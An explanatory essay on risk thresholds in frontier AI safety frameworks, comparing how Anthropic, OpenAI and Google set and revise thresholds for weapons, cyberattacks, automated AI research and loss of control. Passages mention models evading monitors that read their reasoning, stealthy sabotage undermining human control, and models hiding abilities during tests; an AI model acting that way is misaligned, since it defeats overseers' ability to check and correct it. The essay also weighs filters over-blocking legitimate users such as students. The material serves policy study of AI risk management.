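# Lower risk thresholds for releasing frontier AI models, and their cost in delayed or restricted release

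## What is a risk threshold, and what does it mean to lower one?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before the people running an activity have to make it safer or stop. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for decades. In artificial intelligence the idea is newer and mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. Developers publish their limits in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describe the protective measures that particular model abilities require.

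When a model crosses a risk threshold, the company must either add stronger safeguards, meaning measures that reduce the harm the model can do, or hold it back. If the company treats a dangerous model as safe, that is a miss, and it may harm people outside the company. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the company treats a harmless model as dangerous, wastes time and money, and keeps a useful product from its users. Where to put the threshold depends largely on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid a miss.

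### Likelihood, severity and marginal risk

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A proper risk threshold covers both, because neither is much use alone. Judged by likelihood alone, the trivial factual errors that chatbots make every day would matter more than an engineered pandemic, which is unlikely in any given year but could kill millions. One threshold that covers both comes from US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this limit as a model example.

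Few limits in AI are this exact. One recent attempt is a draft US bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill sets numbers for severity but not for likelihood, so much would depend on how officials interpret "imminent". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

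Many of these harms already exist without AI. Criminals, for example, broke into computer networks long before language models could help them. For such harms, the relevant measure is usually marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues want companies to state marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

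A limit on the risk a new model adds depends on what the model is compared with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that some developers use human performance as the baseline, some their own previous model and some competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, the total can grow a lot without any single release looking alarming.

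### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers and regulators use three kinds of threshold, which differ in what they measure and in what they are good for.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. Companies can easily measure this number and forecast it before training starts. But it is only loosely linked to danger, so the threshold catches some safe models and misses some dangerous ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under its rules. Its chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, most of them far from the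 frontier.

A higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations would instead miss some frontier models. Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

Other measures of training also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving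 science problems. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, and testers can measure it with some confidence. Once a model has the ability, the company must add safeguards or pause. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in today's safety frameworks, and in ordinary use "the threshold" usually means a capability threshold together with the rules around it.

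A capability threshold is still a proxy for risk, because whether a pathogen recipe leads to deaths also depends on how many people want to use it, what equipment they have and how well society can respond. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

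A risk threshold in the strict sense, like the aviation limit, sets a limit on harm itself rather than on a proxy for it. That makes it the most principled of the three but also the hardest to use, since nobody has good data on how often AI models contribute to catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues propose using it indirectly. First a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. Then it maps the paths by which a model could lead to harm, and works out the level of capability at which risk would pass the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is used for day-to-day decisions and justified by the risk threshold.

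The terminology is not settled. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its "critical" threshold where a model "would uniquely enable" a particular threat scenario, a definition that falls somewhere between a capability threshold and a risk threshold.

### The gravest risks

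Safety frameworks concentrate on four dangers. The first is chemical and biological weapons, which developers often group with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. The second is cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure such as power and water. The third is automated AI research, where models speed up the development of better models until people can no longer follow or check the process. The fourth is loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight and causes harm on its own. The European Commission's text lists the abilities behind these dangers as possible sources of systemic risk, along with others such as manipulation.

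These dangers begin at different stages. With weapons and cyberattacks, the main worry is a malicious user, so keeping a model from the public removes much of the risk. Automated research and loss of control can start inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, under rules that outsiders know little about. A threshold that governs only general release (availability to the public or to all customers) applies too late for those cases.

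### What "lower" means

Lowering a risk threshold makes it stricter, just as a smoke alarm with a lower threshold goes off with less smoke. This is the opposite of lowering safety standards, though the two phrases are easy to confuse.

Compute thresholds are a simple example. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold tenfold to 10²⁵, IT之家 reported, which would bring more models under the rules. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

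However, a smaller number is not always a stricter rule. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues use this case to show that a limit means little unless one knows which harms it covers. One also needs to know the period of time it covers.

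### Four settings and one imaginary model

A safety framework for AI models has at least four settings that a company could make stricter: the capability that triggers action, the strength of evidence needed to trigger it, the risk the company accepts once safeguards are in place, and the sensitivity of the filters on the released product. People use "lower the threshold" for all of them.

Suppose a company has just finished a model called Larch. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards only if tests demonstrate that a model gives substantial help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a biological weapon. Larch answers written questions about laboratory problems as well as a specialist does.

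The company then runs a trial of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps with or without the model. Seven of the 20 novices with Larch succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it. A gap of three people could easily be luck, but it could also be the first sign of a real effect. The tests have not demonstrated the capability, so the company puts Larch on general release with its ordinary filter.

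**The capability that triggers action.** The company could rewrite the threshold so that specialist-level answers about laboratory work are enough to trigger it. Larch clearly gives such answers, so it would need stronger safeguards. Further trials with novices couldn't change that, because the threshold would no longer depend on what novices can do. If novices could never have turned Larch's advice into a weapon, the result would be a false alarm, and every later model of the same kind would cause another until the company rewrote the threshold again.

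**The strength of evidence.** The company could instead leave the capability in the threshold unchanged and reverse the burden of proof, so that it must act unless tests rule the capability out. This is called precautionary classification. A trial with 40 people rules out very little, so Larch again needs stronger safeguards. This time, though, the company can run a trial with several hundred people, and if the gap disappears, Larch no longer needs the stronger safeguards.

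In November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

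The European Commission's text similarly asks for a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit such margins. A stricter standard of evidence also depends on tests that can rule out danger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these are becoming scarce. If that is right, a company that must act unless tests rule out danger will end up treating almost every new frontier model as dangerous.

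Suppose Larch has crossed the threshold by either route. The company trains it to refuse dangerous requests, adds a stronger filter and tightens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Some risk, called the **residual risk**, always remains after such measures. In safety engineering, the "risk owner" is the person who must either accept this risk or pay for more protection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that role to AI developers.

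Hired testers get past Larch's safeguards in two days. The company would release the model under its old standard, but a lower one requires that a skilled attacker need several weeks. The company then has to delay Larch until it has better safeguards, or release it only to laboratories it has vetted. Lowering this standard has no effect on a model that never crossed the threshold, however dangerous that model may be.

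**The sensitivity of the filters.** Larch's filter scores every conversation from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles work on a weapon, and it blocks anything above 90. If the company lowered the cut-off to 60, Larch would still come out on the same day and to the same customers. The filter would block more would-be attackers, but it would also block a nursing student who asks how anthrax spreads. Blocking legitimate use is called over-blocking, and it affects users a little at a time, whereas a delay would affect everyone at once. A better filter could block the attacker without blocking the student. The European Commission's text encourages this kind of precision but acknowledges that it takes more technical effort than a blunt measure.

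The settings also affect one another. If the company lowers the capability trigger but remains lenient about residual risk, it can declare that Larch has crossed the threshold, add a minimal filter and release the model on the original date. If it becomes strict about residual risk while under pressure to release, the quickest remedy may be to make the filter stricter, which would avoid a delay but block more of users' harmless requests.

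## Where do developers set their thresholds now, and which way have they moved?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that AI developers publish safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, and all three have rewritten their frameworks at least once. Google has mostly become stricter. OpenAI has changed less than it first appears. Anthropic has added some thresholds and dropped others, and it now promises less about what it will do when a model crosses one.

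### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August 2026. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on April 17 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026).

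OpenAI gives each danger two levels. At "High", the company needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model, except in AI research, where it only has to tighten security. At "Critical", it must stop developing the model until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Google has "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic lists abilities, and in one case a way of using models, that call for stronger protection. In simplified form, the main thresholds are these:

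| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could be catastrophic | High: meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
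| New chemical and biological weapons | Can stand in for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
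| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI progress speeds up substantially, or a model can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
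| Loss of control | Models have enough access, autonomy and stealth that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | No High or Critical level, but OpenAI studies related abilities | A lower "tracked" level for models stealthy enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree fairly closely on thresholds for weapons. They also compare the help a model gives with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids comparing each model only with the previous one, which Ziosi and colleagues warned could hide a steady rise in risk.

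The companies differ much more on automated research. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each operation, so progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, giving 81-fold progress (9 × 9). On the same baseline, a year at OpenAI's Critical pace would fit in five normal years of progress and give about 59,000-fold progress.

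Anthropic's threshold would therefore be reached much earlier than OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI's requires a stronger response. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt development. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyze all critical AI development, invest in ambitious security research and test its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies. Where its safeguards fall short, it promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if all of them can show strong safeguards of their own.

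Each framework also has gaps. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although they are among its competitors' main worries. OpenAI's main framework has no level at which loss of control alone would trigger safeguards. OpenAI filled some of that gap in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. Under this framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for loss of control when it works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

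### The capability that triggers action

Google has moved towards stricter thresholds. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below its critical levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. For example, a model that would help a small group carry out a limited chemical attack could reach the tracked level for weapons without reaching the critical one. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google has to assess the risk and apply proportionate safeguards. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both kinds of level.

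Google also sets an alert threshold just below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that the critical level is still distant, Google may move the alert threshold. An outsider would struggle to tell whether Google was sensibly correcting a false alarm or suppressing a real warning. Google also gives no figures for where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins.

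In 2025, OpenAI loosened some parts of its framework and tightened others. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread on its own, to a list of research topics. None of these abilities now triggers safeguards by itself. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. In the same revision, it made AI self-improvement a separate category, with a new High level that calls for tighter security.

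The 2026 document seems at first to go much further. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2026 document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its severity threshold is lower by a factor of dozens for deaths and hundreds for financial losses.

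But the capabilities that trigger action hardly changed. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the old High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats Critical. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company derive its capability threshold from the harm it will accept, so a much lower limit on harm should normally lead to a lower capability threshold. OpenAI lowered only the limit on harm, so a model that fell just short of High in 2025 would probably fall just short of the second tier today.

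**Anthropic and automated research.** The clearest single case of loosening is Anthropic's. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the whole policy containing these thresholds two weeks later.

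The current version no longer includes the entry-level threshold. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of progress doubles. The company accepts that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds with lighter requirements, roughly like those it had before.

The change is partly defensible because the trigger for loss of control is arguably stricter than before. Under the old policy, the entry-level threshold required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The new policy has a separate threshold for misaligned models, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a safety argument as soon as catastrophic sabotage is plausible.

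Anthropic has since twice revised its definition of doubling. In April 2026 it explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it probably was, but it ruled out the reading that would have made the threshold easier to meet, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make progress twice as fast.

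The July revision matters more. Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace flat. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a flat trend might well stay flat. The argument is reasonable, but the threshold now covers fewer cases.

Such details could decide the outcome, because Anthropic was already close to the threshold. In its August risk report, the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, as Zinner describes. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new definition took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had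 not.

**Anthropic and new weapons.** In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To meet the current version, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs to do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon must also be potentially at least as damaging as COVID-19.

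The new threshold is partly stricter, since it concerns a team smaller than a state program, but on balance it looks looser. A model might save a state program years of work and still be unable to stand in for a leading specialist at every step. The new threshold also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and it may have succeeded, but wording that fits one scenario more closely covers fewer of the others.

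### The strength of evidence

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, version 2.0 instead required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so an ambiguous result no longer counted in the model's favor. The same revision loosened the testing. Anthropic could let six months of improvements to a model build up before a full assessment, up from three. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its current models and the threshold, because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to support a precise figure.

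In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, which is a weaker duty than having to show that it has not. The company also writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will settle the question. This lets it use better tests as they appear, but outsiders can no longer check a result against a standard set beforehand.

For AI research, though, Anthropic made the standard of evidence stricter. It counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* a doubling of progress. This allowed it to declare the threshold met in November 2026 based on forecasts. Zinner points out that this is useful because by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it has already happened.

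OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of models after release. In its 2026 document, OpenAI added that it had sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company presented this precautionary classification as an example of past practice, not as a rule, so it could stop without breaking its own framework.

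Google went further with one threshold, its tracked level for stealth. The level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, so a model reaches it even if testers are unsure. Google must then assess the risk periodically, but it has to add safeguards only if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

### The risk that remains after safeguards

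OpenAI's best-known change was to the risk level at which it allows itself to release models. Its first framework, from December 2023, rated risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed the release only of models rated medium or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated this rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments. Two months later, the company adopted its current framework, which allows it to release High models. Comparing only the labels makes it easy to misread this change as raising the limit by a full level.

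However, the labels measure different things. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI planned to score every model before and after safeguards. Its 2023 release rule used the score after safeguards. The 2025 framework classifies the model before safeguards. To see everything the model can do, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI then assesses whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

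Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, gives novices real help with a biological weapon when it has no safeguards. Under the old rule, Larch might score high before safeguards and medium once OpenAI had added filters, and the company could release it. Under the new rule, Larch is a High model whatever filters it has, but OpenAI can still release it if the filters are good enough. The result is the same, so the change is mostly in wording.

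OpenAI loosened its standard for residual risk. The 2023 framework defined "medium" separately for each category, so a reader could in principle check whether a model qualified. The newer standard, "sufficiently minimize", has no such definition. An internal group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards meet it, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice. OpenAI now also allows itself to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

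For the most dangerous models, the 2025 rule is somewhat stricter on paper. The old framework let OpenAI keep developing a model if safeguards brought its score down to "high". The new one requires OpenAI to halt development as soon as a model's capability without safeguards reaches Critical, until it has specified the necessary safeguards. How much protection this gives depends on where Critical begins. When the first framework came out, TheZvi welcomed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but argued that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, given that a mistake at that level could be fatal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Critical label for the first time, to the cyber abilities of the company's model Astra.

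Anthropic loosened this setting more openly. Its early policies committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the company has kept two lists, one of its own plans and one of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its main reason is that a pause by one careful developer might only let less careful ones take the lead.

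In 2025, for example, a model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for new weapons would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, the company's name for the filters, access controls and security measures it applies to models that could help novices make weapons. Now the company plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It has moved protection that would hold up against well-resourced attackers to the list of recommendations.

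Anthropic has also changed how it judges the remaining risk. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now publishes regular risk reports in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that expects large benefits could accept much more risk under this test. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise those commitments.

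In a smaller loosening in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security has to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around its filters than to obtain stolen weights.

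Google moved the other way on the same question. In April 2026 it raised the security it recommends for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may still consider how capable and how well protected other companies' public models are. The risk it accepts can therefore rise as other companies accept more, even though it measures a model's abilities against a fixed baseline. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, describes the revision as an overall improvement that still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

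### The sensitivity of the filters

None of the three frameworks specifies how suspicious a conversation must look before a filter blocks it. Anthropic comes closest by promising that its weapons filters will resist attack at least as well as the first set it deployed, and that it will exempt some trusted users. No company limits how many harmless requests its filters may block. OpenAI asks its internal safety group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but gives no number.

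A company can therefore make its filters much stricter or much more lenient without changing its framework. Someone who read only the published policies would miss a change that users would notice immediately.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from established risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and they cover identifying, analyzing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

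Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances, one of the weakest areas. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, ideally given as numbers for both likelihood and severity. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a reckless company with a precise policy might score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. Still, a company that has not said how much risk it accepts can hardly show that it has stayed within its limit.

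The 2026 revisions, which came after the study, closed only a small part of this gap. OpenAI now gives figures for severity (50 deaths or $1 billion) but none for likelihood. Google refers to "acceptable" levels of risk without defining them. Anthropic compares the damage from new weapons with COVID-19, and otherwise uses "catastrophic" in what it calls its plain meaning. None of the three has published what probability of catastrophe it would accept to release a model.

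## Why might the gravest risks call for a lower threshold?

No leading developer has said what chance of catastrophe it would accept, so nobody can show that a developer's thresholds are too high just by comparing them with its own limit. The case for lower thresholds rests instead on more general arguments. The five most important concern the scale of the harm, the weakness of tests, the time it takes to build safeguards, the people who would suffer, and the difficulty of acting when nobody knows the odds. All five face serious objections, and they are much more convincing for some dangers than for others.

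### Vast and permanent harm

The simplest argument starts from two claims. A few of the harms AI might cause, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo them. Most of the benefits of a release are smaller, and a company that delays can still provide them later. If both claims are true, even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the ordinary benefits of a release. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths amounts to 1,000 deaths on average. Companies should therefore act on weaker signs of danger when the possible harm is this large.

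A harm's permanence is a reason for caution, apart from its scale. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) argued that when regulators know little about how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Similarly, a company that holds a model back for a month loses a month of sales but can still release the model once it knows more. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it can never recall the copies.

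The problem is that nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance of something that has never happened. Anyone who wants a stricter rule can imagine a bigger disaster, give it a tiny probability and multiply the two. The same method could justify a looser rule, since one can also imagine a disaster that only a more advanced AI could prevent. In *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on regulation under uncertainty, Sunstein describes a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily on eliminating even one of them, it might have nothing left for hazards that are merely very bad but 90% likely.

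Defenders of precaution usually reply that only credible threats should count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for example on precedent or analogy. An AI company could meet this test by tracing the steps from a model's ability to the harm. A vague worry that a powerful model might do something terrible would fail, but the threat of novices using a model to make a known pathogen would pass, because the pathogen exists, people have tried to use biological weapons before, and testers can measure how much the model helps.

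Sunstein also shows that regulators can sometimes act without exact probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting. With AI, people often disagree about the low end of the range. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. The scale of a credible catastrophe is a good reason to treat it more strictly than an ordinary harm, but a company can't work out from scale alone how low its threshold should be.

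### Tests that find too little

Testers may have a few weeks with a new model, while far more users will have months or years. Models also become more capable after testing, as people write better prompts, connect them to new tools or set several models to work together. A company that waits until its tests demonstrate a dangerous ability will therefore often act too late. Raman and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into thresholds and want testers to study how abilities and models interact. They also treat deception during tests as a danger relevant to all the others. A model that can hide its abilities may seem safe even in a thorough test.

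However, a wide margin causes more false alarms, and people start to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool that overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. AI developers already face some skepticism. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's work on AI risks has brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". If a company announces a dangerous model every few months and nothing bad happens, officials and customers may ignore a later warning that is correct.

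Precaution can also distort what people believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Harris and Søren Holm's objection that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a false picture of the world. The philosopher Stephen John answers that science and regulation need different standards, because scientists seek the truth while regulators mainly try to prevent harm.

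A company can apply this by reporting only what its tests showed while still taking precautions. It could announce that its tests found no sign that the model substantially helps novices, that the tests were too small to be conclusive, and that it has added filters for now. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company won't have to retract any claim.

False alarms also do less damage when the response is mild. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could set a series of thresholds. Crossing the lowest might only require it to run more tests or notify its board, and only the highest would stop a release. But this doesn't help if tests can no longer rule out danger in any new model, as some people already fear, because every model then gets the same label.

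### Safeguards that take time

The threshold has to come before the point where the danger begins, by at least as much as models improve while engineers build the safeguards. Engineers have to design a filter, train it and let testers attack it before a company can rely on it. Better security for the model weights may take longer, since it can involve new hardware and changes to how staff work. If a company sets the threshold exactly where the danger begins, its models will reach that point with no protection ready, and the company will have to either stop or take the risk.

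Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, new models gain three points a month, and safeguards take four months to build. Work on the safeguards then has to start when models score 68 (80 − 4 × 3). If progress is six points a month, work has to start at 56. So faster progress calls for a lower threshold, even if models become dangerous at the same score.

Amodei believes progress has sped up in this way. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He wants developers to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology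 by experimenting on bacteria.

Others doubt that restricting models is the best use of effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad range of defenses and consider the most neglected to be resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For pandemics, resilience might include vaccine stockpiles and checks on synthetic DNA orders. For cyberattacks, it might include backups and faster software fixes. These defenses work whichever model an attacker uses, whereas one company's threshold covers only its own models.

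Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology.

The main reply is that building resilience also takes time. A hospital can't replace its old computers in the few weeks between a test result and a release, nor can a country build a vaccine factory. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and mainly object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Howell's argument is weaker against safety frameworks, which mostly deal with harms that people have foreseen for years. Trial and error is also too dangerous a way for society to learn about engineered pandemics.

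Still, the resilience objection limits what a lower threshold can achieve. If a company delays a model by three months and nobody uses those months to prepare, the delay only postpones the danger. If society does become better prepared, the same model will pose less risk, and the company could reasonably raise the threshold again.

### Harm to other people

A company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue. If the model contributes to a pandemic, most of the people killed will not be its customers, and the company can't pay more in compensation than it is worth. The company therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the public would, and its own thresholds will tend to be too high.

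Suppose releasing Larch early would earn its developer $200 million but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million. The early release is therefore a good bet for the company, even though it's a bad one for society if nobody else benefits.

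Koessler and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to decide, after measuring a risk, that it was acceptable. A threshold set in advance makes this harder, but it also gives them a reason to produce low estimates. On fairness, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Simon Caney's argument about climate change that almost all the benefits of taking the risk go to the people who take it, not to those who would suffer.

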